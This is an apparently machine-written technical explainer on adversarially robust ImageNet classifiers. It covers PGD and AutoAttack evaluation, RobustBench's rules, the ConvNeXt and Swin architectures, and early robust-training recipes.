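# ConvNeXt and Swin in adversarially robust ImageNet training

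## What the ImageNet L-infinity benchmark measures

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. ImageNet is the standard large test for image classifiers. It contains photographs in 1,000 classes, with a separate validation set of 50,000 images for measuring accuracy. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to return the right label even when someone has slightly altered the picture to cause an error.

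Ordinary networks have essentially no adversarial robustness. The software package of *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists results for a normally trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network that was the default ImageNet model for years. The network correctly labels 76.52% of unmodified test images, but 0.00% after an attack that may shift each pixel value by at most 4 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

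The best networks on RobustBench, the public ranking for this kind of test, now keep almost 60% accuracy under attack. Since 2023, its top ImageNet places have gone to ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose design borrows from transformers, and Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. At equal size, the two score within about one percentage point of each other, so the exact definition of the score matters.

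### Adversarial examples and the 4/255 ball

Write an image as a long vector x of pixel values, with correct label y. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ that the classifier labels wrongly, although the change δ is so small that a person would still answer y. "Small" needs a definition, and the most common one limits the largest single change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

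The L-infinity ball around an image x is the set of images within distance ε of x in the L-infinity norm. It is a box, because each pixel value can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others.

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive these numbers rescaled to the range 0 to 1, which is why the radius is written as 4/255. The attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything between 116 and 124. That is hard to notice by eye, but a 224 × 224 pixel image with three colours has 150,528 such values, and the attacker can coordinate the changes to all of them.

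Other norms constrain the attacker differently. An L2 bound limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an L1 bound limits the sum of their absolute values, so both allow a large change to a few pixels. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) uses L2 and L1 attacks to test networks trained only against L-infinity attacks, which is a fair check of whether a network is robust in general or only to the type of attack used in training.

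Each network gets two scores in this setup. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is ideally the share it classifies correctly for every allowed δ, but in practice it is the share still correct after the strongest attack anyone has run. Neither score measures accuracy against an attacker who rotates the image or pastes a patch over part of it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who introduced the ranking in *RobustBench*, concede that robustness to small perturbations of this kind is necessary but not sufficient, and that a good score does not guarantee safety in a real deployment.

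### Training on attacked images

Nearly everything in the ImageNet ranking descends from one idea, adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. Normal training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the worst-case loss small:

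$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here f is the network and L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause, and the trainer tries to minimize it.

No formula gives the inner maximum, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step begins with a batch of images and a starting δ for each, either zero or a random point in the box. A forward and a backward pass through the network yield the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. The attack then moves each value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss, and clips any value that has left the box back to its edge:

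$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

The clipping is the "projection" Π. With α = 2/255, a pixel value of 120 whose gradient stays positive goes to 122, then to 124, and stays there because 126 lies outside the box. In k-step adversarial training, the trainer repeats this process for k rounds, then computes the loss on the altered images and updates the weights as in normal training.

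Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD can stand in for a true maximum by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and running it until the loss levelled off. The attack ended at many different points, but the losses there were nearly equal, with no outliers. So one run is about as good as another, at least for attacks that rely on gradients. The experiment used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). ImageNet trainers typically stop the attack after one to three steps instead of running it to a plateau, so their training only loosely approximates the objective above.

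They stop early to save compute. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass, and the weight update needs one more, so k-step training takes about k + 1 times as much compute as normal training. Singh and colleagues count 150 passes per image for 50 epochs (runs through the training set) with a 2-step attack, and 1,200 for 300 epochs with a 3-step attack.

PGD also has an awkward free parameter, the step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that with a fixed step the loss soon stalls, and that the result depends heavily on the value chosen. Their variant, Auto-PGD or APGD, sets the step as it goes:

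- It starts with a step of 2ε, enough to carry a pixel value from one side of the box to the other, and adds some momentum from the previous move.
- At fixed checkpoints it looks back. If fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, it halves the step. It also halves the step if the best loss has stopped improving since a checkpoint that left the step unchanged.
- After each halving it restarts from the best point found so far.

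The iteration budget is the only number the user has to choose. With a budget of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search is broad at first and becomes more local.

APGD was made for testing, but it also works in training. Singh and colleagues trained the same small ConvNeXt for 50 epochs with 2-step PGD and again with 2-step APGD. The PGD version reached 72.8% clean and 45.4% robust accuracy, while the APGD version reached 71.0% and 46.5%. With only two steps, APGD's schedule for halving the step size can hardly take effect, so most of the difference presumably comes from its large first step.

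### Why the attack must be strong

When an attack fails, the box may still contain an image that the model misclassifies. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. Computing the true value is intractable for networks of useful size. Some methods prove a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues leave them out of the ranking because these bounds are often far below the true value.

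Published evaluations used to overstate robust accuracy severely. When Croce and Hein retested 49 published deterministic models, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of the models and 30 points for 8.

One common cause of overestimated robustness is the scale of the logits, the raw class scores a network computes before it outputs probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves every decision the same, but it brings the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. A PGD attack then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust even though it is exactly as fragile as before. Researchers call this gradient masking.

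Croce and Hein's AutoAttack test suite runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

**APGD with cross-entropy** is the plain strong attack: 100 iterations towards any wrong label.

**APGD with a targeted DLR loss** deals with the scaling trick. DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. For a chosen wrong class t the attack maximises

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

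where z are the logits and π₁, π₃ and π₄ mark the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest of them. Any common factor cancels out of the fraction. The attack runs 100 iterations against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.

**FAB**, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest change to an image that flips its label (Croce and Hein, 2019, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*). It repeatedly approximates the boundary between two classes as a flat plane and steps onto that plane while staying near the original image. AutoAttack then checks whether the change fits in the box. FAB has no step size to tune and gives the same result however the logits are scaled. It too runs against nine target classes, because the untargeted version would need far too much memory with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

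**Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the network. It is the weakest of the four attacks on most models, but it is useful when the gradients are misleading.

Three of the networks that Croce and Hein tested show how the parts complement each other. They are an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from Engstrom and colleagues and two CIFAR-10 defences, one from Atzmon and colleagues and one from Xiao and colleagues. The figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly.

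| | Engstrom ResNet-50, ImageNet, 4/255 | Atzmon network, CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Xiao network, CIFAR-10, 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.4 | 81.30 | 79.28 |
| Robust accuracy as first reported | 33.38 | 43.17 | 52.4 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 31.0 | 79.67 | 39.99 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 27.7 | 41.16 | 32.34 |
| FAB, targeted | 28.4 | 40.73 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 46.8 | 47.99 | 20.44 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 27.6 | 40.22 | 18.50 |

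On the Atzmon network, the cross-entropy attack barely lowers accuracy, while the scale-invariant attacks halve it. On the Xiao network, FAB changes no decisions and the gradient-free attack lowers accuracy the most. The ImageNet network, which had ordinary adversarial training, shows neither pattern, and targeted APGD alone comes within 0.1 points of the full suite. ConvNeXt and Swin models trained in the ordinary way behave like the ImageNet network.

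AutoAttack is still the usual choice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it because it has fixed settings, checks convergence automatically and combines different attacks. These features satisfy much of an older checklist for sound evaluation by Carlini and colleagues. The checklist also includes adaptive attacks, which no fixed suite can provide because a person has to design each one against a particular defence.

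### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench runs AutoAttack under the same conditions for every model. For ImageNet, it uses a radius of 4/255 and a fixed set of 5,000 images drawn at random from the 50,000 in the validation set. The attacks run in sequence, each only on the images where all earlier attacks failed. An image therefore counts as robust only after 1,000 iterations of APGD, 900 of FAB and 5,000 random queries have all failed, whereas a typical training attack takes two or three steps per image.

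The ranking admits only classifiers that a standard attack can test fairly. Croce and colleagues set three conditions:

- The network must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, which excludes defences that round the pixel values first.
- Its forward pass must be deterministic, because random layers make gradients noisy and the score itself ambiguous.
- It must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because attackers can hardly compute gradients through one.

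Defences that break these conditions often make attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust. The authors admit that the rules could bias research away from such defences, and they promise to relax them when reliable tests exist. Submitters must also provide a public paper and share the trained weights, though not necessarily with the public. The maintainers repeat the evaluation themselves and mark entries without weights as unverified.

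The benchmark lets designers resize and crop images as they like, and the radius stays at 4/255 even though a larger input gives the attacker more values to change. Croce and colleagues treat input resolution as a design choice, like the architecture. That is defensible, but two entries in the ranking can then differ in resolution as well as in weights and layers.

Each entry can have two robust accuracies. The AutoAttack score comes from the standard suite, and the "best known" score is the lowest from any evaluation, including adaptive attacks by outsiders. For most entries, the two scores are identical or nearly so. The CIFAR-10 leader of 2021, for example, had 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% after its developers added another attack. The gap was much larger for the Xiao network, whose robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random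 restarts instead of one. AutoAttack has since printed a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks left.

No one has to test an entry with further attacks, so an AutoAttack score that has not been revised may mean either that the model resisted every further attack or that no one tried any. This is probably a minor problem for plain adversarially trained networks.

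Repeating the test changes the result very little. A robust ResNet-18 averaged 25.31% over four random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.010 points. Changing the release of the image-processing library had a larger effect, moving clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points on the same 5,000 images. Neither figure includes the sampling error from using these particular images, which is larger still.

### Layers, parameters and FLOPs

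The networks in the ranking are built on two kinds of layer. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, say 3 × 3, across the image. At each position it outputs a weighted sum of the values under the grid, so each output depends only on nearby values. The weights are the same at every position and stay fixed after training.

Self-attention represents each patch of the image as a vector and replaces that vector with a weighted average of information from other patches. The network computes the weights separately for each image, based on how well each pair of patches matches, so distant patches can influence each other directly.

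Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a network's size. FLOPs measure the computation for one forward pass on one image. The figures for robust ImageNet models count multiply-add operations, in billions (G). A layer can have few parameters but need a lot of computation. For example, a 3 × 3 convolution that turns three colour channels into 64 feature channels has 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 weights, not counting a few constants. If its output has 112 × 112 positions, it uses each weight 12,544 times, for a total of about 21.7 million multiply-adds. Doubling the image's height and width quadruples the computation but doesn't change the parameter count.

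Networks of similar size can need different amounts of computation. For a 224 × 224 image, Singh and colleagues report that the base-size ConvNeXt has 88.6 million parameters and needs 15.4 billion operations. A base-size ViT, the plain vision transformer with attention over the whole image, has slightly fewer parameters (86.6 million) but needs 17.6 billion operations, about 14% more. Adversarial training repeats this extra computation at every attack step.

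## How ConvNeXt and Swin are built

Swin is a modified vision transformer (ViT). ConvNeXt is a ResNet that its designers rebuilt, one part at a time, to resemble Swin. Both are easiest to understand by starting with the plain ViT.

### ViT: one resolution and global attention

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied a standard language transformer to images with as few changes as possible. The network cuts a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. A linear layer, which multiplies its input by a learned matrix, turns the 768 colour values of each patch into a vector, whose entries are called channels. The base version, ViT-B, uses 768 channels in all 12 of its blocks. Attention alone ignores where a patch lies, so the network adds a learned position vector to each patch's vector. It also includes one extra vector alongside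 the 196 patch vectors, and the classifier predicts the image's class from the final state of that extra vector.

A block has two halves. In the first half, self-attention moves information between patches. In the second, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), here two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them, processes each patch separately, widening it from 768 channels to 3,072 and back. Each half begins with a normalisation, which rescales the numbers to a standard range, and ends by adding its input to its output. This addition, called a residual connection, makes deep networks easier to train.

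ViT has almost no built-in information about which patches are neighbours, so it must learn spatial relations from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViT models on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation, the models were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. They matched or beat the ResNets only after pre-training on 14 million to 300 million images. Global attention also needs much more computation at high resolution, because doubling an image's height and width gives 4 times as many patches and 16 times as many pairs of patches to compare.

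### Swin: four stages and shifted windows

*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) keeps ViT's two-part block but restricts its attention to small windows and lowers the resolution as the network gets deeper. Swin starts from patches of 4 × 4 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image becomes a 56 × 56 grid of 3,136 positions. In the smallest version, Swin-T, a linear layer maps each patch's 48 colour values to 96 channels.

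The blocks form four stages. Between stages, a patch merging layer concatenates the vectors of each 2 × 2 group of neighbouring positions, quadrupling the number of channels, and a linear layer then halves that number. The grid shrinks from 56 × 56 to 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7, while the channels grow from 96 to 192, 384 and 768. ResNets use the same sequence of grids. After the last stage, the network averages the 49 vectors, and a linear layer computes the class scores.

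Global attention on the first grid would cost too much. For a grid of h × w positions with C channels, one attention layer needs the following numbers of multiply-add operations, where M is the side of a window:

$$\Omega_{\text{global}} = 4hwC^2 + 2(hw)^2C \qquad \Omega_{\text{window}} = 4hwC^2 + 2M^2hwC$$

The first term covers the linear layers inside attention and is the same for global and windowed attention. The second covers comparing and averaging positions. It grows with the square of the number of positions under global attention, but only in proportion to that number when the window size is fixed, as in Swin (M = 7). On the first grid of Swin-T, a global layer would need about 2.0 billion operations, while a windowed layer needs about 0.15 billion. The whole of Swin-T needs 4.5 billion, so global attention in the two blocks of the first stage would need almost 90% of that total.

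Each of the 49 positions in a 7 × 7 window attends only to positions in that window. If the windows never moved, no information could cross their borders within a stage. Every second block therefore shifts the window grid by 3 positions in each direction, so that positions on opposite sides of an old border now share a window. Shifting leaves fragments at the edges of the map, which would increase the number of windows in the first stage from 64 to 81, many of them incomplete. Swin's implementation rolls the map around so that the fragments fill complete windows, and masks out attention between fragments that aren't adjacent in the original map. Swin-T reached 81.3% clean accuracy with shifting and 80.2% without it.

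Swin also replaces ViT's position vectors with a relative position bias. Attention runs in several parallel "heads", each on its own group of 32 channels, and each head computes

$$\mathrm{SoftMax}\left(QK^T/\sqrt{d} + B\right)V$$

Here d is 32, and Q, K and V are 49 × 32 matrices that linear layers compute from the window's contents. The softmax turns each row of the match scores QKᵀ into positive weights that sum to 1, and these weights average the rows of V. The matrix B adds a learned number for each relative offset, such as "two up, one left". Accuracy fell to 80.1% without position information and to 80.5% with ViT-style position vectors.

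Liu and colleagues also tested attention with a sliding window, which gives every position a neighbourhood centred on itself, as a convolution does. Accuracy was practically the same, at 81.4%, but even with an optimised implementation the network processed only 488 images per second, against 755 with shifted windows. A convolution can slide its window efficiently because it applies the same weights at every position, which is a reason to test whether it could replace Swin's attention.

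### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (its first author is a different Liu from the Swin paper's). They changed a ResNet-50 step by step towards Swin-T without adding attention, then repeated the procedure from the deeper ResNet-200 towards Swin-B. Each row below includes all the changes above it.

| Change | Clean accuracy, ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T (%) | FLOPs (G) | Clean accuracy, ResNet-200 to ConvNeXt-B (%) |
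|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet | 76.13 | 4.09 | 78.20 |
| Modern training recipe | 78.82 | 4.09 | 81.14 |
| Stage ratio | 79.36 | 4.53 | 81.33 |
| Patch stem | 79.51 | 4.42 | 81.59 |
| Depthwise convolution | 78.28 | 2.35 | 80.54 |
| More channels | 80.50 | 5.27 | 81.85 |
| Inverted bottleneck | 80.64 | 4.64 | 82.64 |
| Depthwise convolution first in the block | 79.92 | 4.07 | 82.04 |
| 7 × 7 kernels | 80.57 | 4.15 | 82.30 |
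| GELU for ReLU | 80.62 | 4.15 | 82.19 |
| One activation per block | 81.27 | 4.15 | 82.71 |
| One normalisation per block | 81.41 | 4.15 | 83.17 |
| LayerNorm for BatchNorm | 81.47 | 4.46 | 83.35 |
| Separate downsampling | 81.97 | 4.49 | 83.60 |
| *Swin-T and Swin-B* | *81.30* | *4.50* | *83.50* |

Changing only the training recipe produced the largest gain, about half of the total improvement in both columns, so older comparisons between ResNets and transformers partly measured differences in training. The new recipe is close to Swin's own and trains for 300 epochs instead of 90, with the AdamW optimiser. It also changes the training images heavily and at random. RandAugment applies random distortions, Mixup blends two images, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. Finally, the recipe skips random blocks during training and moves a little of the target probability from the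 correct class to the others.

The next two changes concern the overall layout. The first changes the number of blocks in the four stages from ResNet-50's 3, 4, 6 and 3 to 3, 3, 9 and 3, in line with Swin-T's ratio of 1:1:3:1. (The ResNet-200 version also gained channels at this step, to keep its FLOPs level.) The second replaces the stem, the first layer of the network. ResNet's stem shrinks the image with an overlapping 7 × 7 convolution and a pooling layer. The new patch stem uses a single 4 × 4 convolution that moves 4 pixels at a time, so its patches don't overlap. The patch stem made almost no difference to clean accuracy, although Singh and colleagues later replaced it with a convolutional stem in their robust models.

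A standard convolution mixes positions and channels at once. A depthwise convolution applies a separate filter to each channel, so it mixes only positions, and 1 × 1 convolutions, which are linear layers applied at each position, mix the channels. Attention and the MLP separate the two kinds of mixing in a similar way. With 64 channels, a standard 3 × 3 convolution has 36,864 weights and a depthwise one has 576. Switching to depthwise convolutions almost halved the FLOPs but lowered accuracy by more than a point. Widening the network from 64 to 96 channels, the width of Swin-T, more than made up for the loss.

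A ResNet-50 block narrows its input, convolves it and widens it again. ConvNeXt instead uses an inverted bottleneck, whose inner layer is four times as wide as the input, like a transformer's MLP. ConvNeXt also moves the depthwise convolution to the front of the block, where there are fewer channels, just as attention comes before the MLP in a transformer. This move lowered accuracy but reduced the computation that large kernels need. Enlarging the kernels from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 recovered the lost accuracy and added only 0.08 billion operations. Kernels of 9 × 9 and 11 × 11 gave no further gain, and in the larger network accuracy stopped improving at 5 × 5.

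The remaining changes are small adjustments inside and between blocks. ResNets usually use ReLU, a nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero. Replacing it with GELU, a smoother version, had no measurable effect, but using GELU only once per block, between the two linear layers, added 0.65 points. Removing all but one normalisation helped a little. ResNets usually use BatchNorm, which rescales each channel with statistics from the whole training batch, while LayerNorm rescales across the channels at each position, as *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) explains. LayerNorm works poorly in an unmodified ResNet, but in the rebuilt network it matched BatchNorm or did slightly better.

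Finally, ResNet halves the resolution inside the first block of a stage, whereas Swin uses a separate layer. Liu and colleagues put a 2 × 2 convolution with a stride of 2 between stages. Training diverged until they added a LayerNorm before each of these layers, after the stem, and after the final average pooling. Accuracy then rose to 81.97%.

The ResNet-50 column averages three training runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.18 points, so the gains from the patch stem, GELU and LayerNorm could all be noise. The effect of each step also depends on the order, as the LayerNorm case shows, so the table doesn't show what each part contributes on its own. Still, a network with no attention reached Swin's clean accuracy with the same compute, using only parts known from earlier convolutional networks. Its lead over Swin is 0.67 points at the small size and only 0.10 at the larger one. None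 of these runs measured robust accuracy, so they don't show whether the same changes make a network harder to attack.

### One block of each, side by side

In both ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, stage 3 contains half of the blocks. Its grid has 14 × 14 positions with 384 channels each, and both kinds of block take in and return a tensor (an array of numbers) of that shape.

| Part of the block | ConvNeXt | Swin |
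|---|---|---|
| Input | 14 × 14 × 384 | 14 × 14 × 384 |
| First normalisation | None | LayerNorm: 14 × 14 × 384 |
| Exchange between positions | 7 × 7 depthwise convolution: 14 × 14 × 384 | Cut into 4 windows: 4 × 49 × 384 |
| | | Linear layers for Q, K and V: three tensors of 4 × 49 × 384, split into 12 heads of 32 channels |
| | | Attention weights: 4 × 12 × 49 × 49 |
| | | Weighted averages, heads rejoined: 4 × 49 × 384 |
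| | | Linear layer, windows reassembled: 14 × 14 × 384 |
| First residual connection | None | Add the block's input |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm: 14 × 14 × 384 | LayerNorm: 14 × 14 × 384 |
| Widening linear layer | 14 × 14 × 1,536 | 14 × 14 × 1,536 |
| Nonlinear function | GELU | GELU |
| Narrowing linear layer | 14 × 14 × 384 | 14 × 14 × 384 |
| Last residual connection | Add the block's input | Add the result of the first residual connection |

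The two columns are practically identical from the normalisation before the MLP onwards. The published ConvNeXt models also multiply the block's output by a learned factor for each channel, called LayerScale, before the last addition. The architectures differ mainly in how positions exchange information. ConvNeXt uses 49 fixed weights per channel, while Swin computes 49 × 49 weights per head and window for each image.

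The depthwise convolution in a ConvNeXt block has 18,816 weights and accounts for about 1.6% of the block's multiply-adds, while attention with its linear layers has about 590,000 weights and accounts for about 35% in a Swin block. ConvNeXt-T uses the saved computation for more blocks. Its 9 blocks in stage 3 need about 2.1 billion multiply-adds in total, almost exactly as many as Swin-T's 6.

Liu and colleagues cite a supporting experiment by Qi Han and colleagues, who replaced the attention in Swin with depthwise convolutions and got comparable accuracy.

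### Sizes, costs and common features

Larger versions have more blocks, mostly in stage 3, or more channels. Swin-S, B and L each have 2, 2, 18 and 2 blocks in stages 1 to 4, and the corresponding ConvNeXts have 3, 3, 27 and 3. Both families start with 96 channels at sizes T and S, 128 at B and 192 at L, and double the number at each stage after the first. The figures below, which Liu and colleagues compiled, are for 224 × 224 images. The last column is for networks first trained on ImageNet-22K, a larger collection of about 14 million images in 21,841 classes.

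| Network | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (G) | Clean accuracy, ImageNet only (%) | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-22K first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 4.5 | 82.1 | 82.9 |
| Swin-T | 28 | 4.5 | 81.3 | – |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 8.7 | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| Swin-S | 50 | 8.7 | 83.0 | – |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 15.4 | 83.8 | 85.8 |
| Swin-B | 88 | 15.4 | 83.5 | 85.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 34.4 | 84.3 | 86.6 |
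| Swin-L | 197 | 34.5 | – | 86.3 |
| ViT-B | 87 | 17.6 | 81.8 | – |

The ConvNeXt scores are slightly higher than in the step-by-step experiments, which did not use the final models' running average of the weights. The ViT-B score comes from DeiT, a later training recipe that made ViT work well on ImageNet alone.

The ConvNeXt team deliberately matched Swin's complexity at every model size, so the two families have nearly identical sizes. Both have a stem of 4 × 4 patches, four stages with the same grid sizes, separate downsampling layers, 7 × 7 neighbourhoods, LayerNorm, GELU and an MLP that expands the width fourfold. ViT shares the last three, but not the four stages or the local neighbourhoods.

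Another experiment by Liu and colleagues helps separate the effect of the layout from that of attention. They arranged ConvNeXt blocks as in a ViT, with 16 × 16 patches and one resolution throughout. At base size, this "isotropic" ConvNeXt reached 82.0% clean accuracy, compared with 81.8% for ViT-B and 83.8% for the ordinary four-stage ConvNeXt-B, which used fewer FLOPs. So switching from attention to convolution changed accuracy by 0.2 points, and switching to four stages changed it by 1.8. The comparison is imperfect because ViT-B had a different training recipe and the two ConvNeXts differ in depth and width, but the gap between the two effects is large.

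The families differ in more than whether their weights are fixed or computed. A ConvNeXt kernel is centred on each position, while a Swin position at the corner of a window can draw on positions to only one side of it, horizontally and vertically, until the next block shifts the grid. If an object in the image moves by a whole number of grid steps, a convolution's output moves with it, apart from effects at the image border. Swin's output values can change as well as move, because the object now lies differently in its window. In Swin's last stage, a single window covers the whole 7 × 7 map, so each position can draw on every other.

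ConvNeXt accepts larger images without modification, whereas Swin's position bias must be interpolated if the window size changes. At 384 × 384 pixels, ConvNeXt-B needs 45.0 billion operations and Swin-B needs 47.1 billion.

Equal FLOPs don't guarantee equal speed either. On an older V100 graphics processor, ConvNeXt-B classified 292 images per second and Swin-B 287. On the newer A100, with a memory layout and number format suited to convolutions, ConvNeXt-B classified 969 and Swin-B 663. Liu and colleagues call the A100 test preliminary, and it timed classification, not training.

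### ConvNeXt V2

In *ConvNeXt V2*, Woo, Debnath and colleagues (2023) adapted the network to masked autoencoding, a form of pre-training without labels. During pre-training, 60% of an image's 32 × 32 pixel patches are hidden, and the network learns to fill them in. A transformer can leave the hidden patches out of its input, but an ordinary convolution needs the full grid, and information then leaks from the hidden regions. The team therefore used sparse convolutions, which compute only at visible positions, and converted them back to ordinary ones after pre-training. Using sparse convolutions raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy after fine-tuning from 79.3% to 83.7%, still no better than the 83.8% from ordinary training with labels.

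The team traced the problem to the widened layer of the block, where many channels were dead, saturated or copies of one another. Their remedy, Global Response Normalization (GRN), makes the channels compete. For channel i of C channels, with values Xᵢ over the whole grid, the layer computes

$$Y_i = \gamma\, X_i\, \frac{\|X_i\|_2}{\tfrac{1}{C}\sum_j \|X_j\|_2} + \beta + X_i$$

The fraction is large for channels that respond more strongly than average and small for weaker ones. The learned parameters γ and β start at zero, so the layer initially passes its input through unchanged. GRN raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy to 84.6% and kept the parameter count at 89 million. The V2 block also drops LayerScale, as *A multimodal method based on cross-attention and convolution for postoperative infection diagnosis* (2023) notes in describing its own image encoder.

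The final V2 models outperformed the original networks, which were trained with labels, by 0.9 points at size T, 1.1 at B and 1.5 at L. Woo and colleagues found GRN most effective with masked pre-training, so these gains come from the architecture and the training method together. GRN also makes the block slightly less local because its norm is computed over the whole grid. Every position in a V2 block therefore receives a summary of the entire image, unlike in a V1 block.

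## Robust ImageNet models from 2020 to 2022

### ResNets and the cost of ImageNet

Every robust ImageNet classifier from before 2022 in RobustBench's model collection is a ResNet. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained the best of them for *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, a study of whether robust networks are better starting points than ordinary ones for other image tasks, such as recognising aircraft or flowers. They trained ResNets at several attack radii, each from random weights for 90 epochs with a 3-step attack.

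At radius 4/255, their ResNet-50 has 64.02% clean and 34.96% robust accuracy in the list that Croce and colleagues maintain. Its robust accuracy is about 6 points higher than that of the best earlier ResNet-50. The WideResNet-50-2, which is twice as wide and needs 2.8 times the computation, has 68.46% clean and 38.14% robust accuracy. Compared with normal training, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 12 points for the ResNet-50 and by fewer than 9 for the WideResNet-50-2.

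The 38.14% score still led the ImageNet ranking two years later, when Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) wrote *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*. Work on CIFAR-10 had moved much faster, with the best score in the collection at a radius of 8/255 rising from 59.53% in 2019 to 66.56% in March 2021. The collection now holds 75 CIFAR-10 networks and 29 ImageNet networks defended against L-infinity attacks. Only 10 of the ImageNet networks date from 2022 or earlier.

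Adversarial training takes much more computation on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, and a 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 one. One epoch covers more than 1,200 times as many pixels, not counting the extra passes for the attack. One of the smaller networks that Debenedetti and colleagues trained at full scale took 19.5 hours on 64 cores of Google's TPU chips, and the largest took 39. Few groups had the computing resources to repeat such runs with different settings.

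Singh and colleagues point out that runs could also fail, leaving a network that classifies almost nothing correctly. Researchers couldn't assume that what worked on CIFAR-10 would work on ImageNet. Heavy augmentation (strong random changes to the training images) had helped convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but it ruined some ImageNet runs. Transformers were hard to study on CIFAR-10. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained a small transformer on it from random weights, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 39.49%, compared with 56.14% for the same network after adversarial pre-training on ImageNet.

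### A light recipe for transformers

Some 2021 papers claimed that transformers are inherently more robust than convolutional networks, mostly based on normally trained networks. Without adversarial training, both kinds score 0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. In *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?* (2021), Bai and colleagues found that the two were about equally robust after adversarial training. A ResNet-50 with GELU instead of ReLU reached 35.51% robust accuracy, and DeiT-S, a small ViT, reached 35.50%. DeiT-S collapsed under the usual heavy augmentation, so they had to increase the augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs.

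Debenedetti and colleagues suspected that the training recipe was limiting the robustness of transformers. They chose XCiT, a transformer whose attention weights relate channels, rather than positions, to one another. Each XCiT block also has two depthwise convolutions, which pass information between neighbouring patches, so XCiT is a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network.

The usual recipe for normal training combined RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and Random Erasing, which blanks out a random rectangle, with a weight decay of 0.05, which shrinks all the weights a little at every update. To save compute while searching for a better recipe, the team trained a tiny XCiT with 3 million parameters on 100 of the 1,000 classes and tried all 16 combinations of the four augmentations. When trained with none of them, the network classified 39.22% of images correctly under the cross-entropy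 APGD attack, compared with 35.38% when trained with all four. Its clean accuracy was also 10 points higher without them.

The final recipe keeps only random cropping, flipping and colour changes. It raises the attack radius linearly to its full value over the first 10 epochs, and it uses a weight decay of 0.5. Applied one at a time to XCiT-S12 on the full dataset, the changes had these effects:

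| Recipe for XCiT-S12, each row including those above | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 71.68 | 28.70 |
| Gradual increase of the attack radius | 71.98 | 29.36 |
| Light augmentation | 71.70 | 38.78 |
| Larger weight decay | 72.34 | 41.78 |

Light augmentation accounts for 9.4 of the 13.1 points. In normal training the old settings did better, giving XCiT-S12 80.53% clean accuracy against 78.96% with the new ones. The team argues that the attack already makes every training image harder, so heavy augmentation uses up the network's capacity without helping it generalise. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

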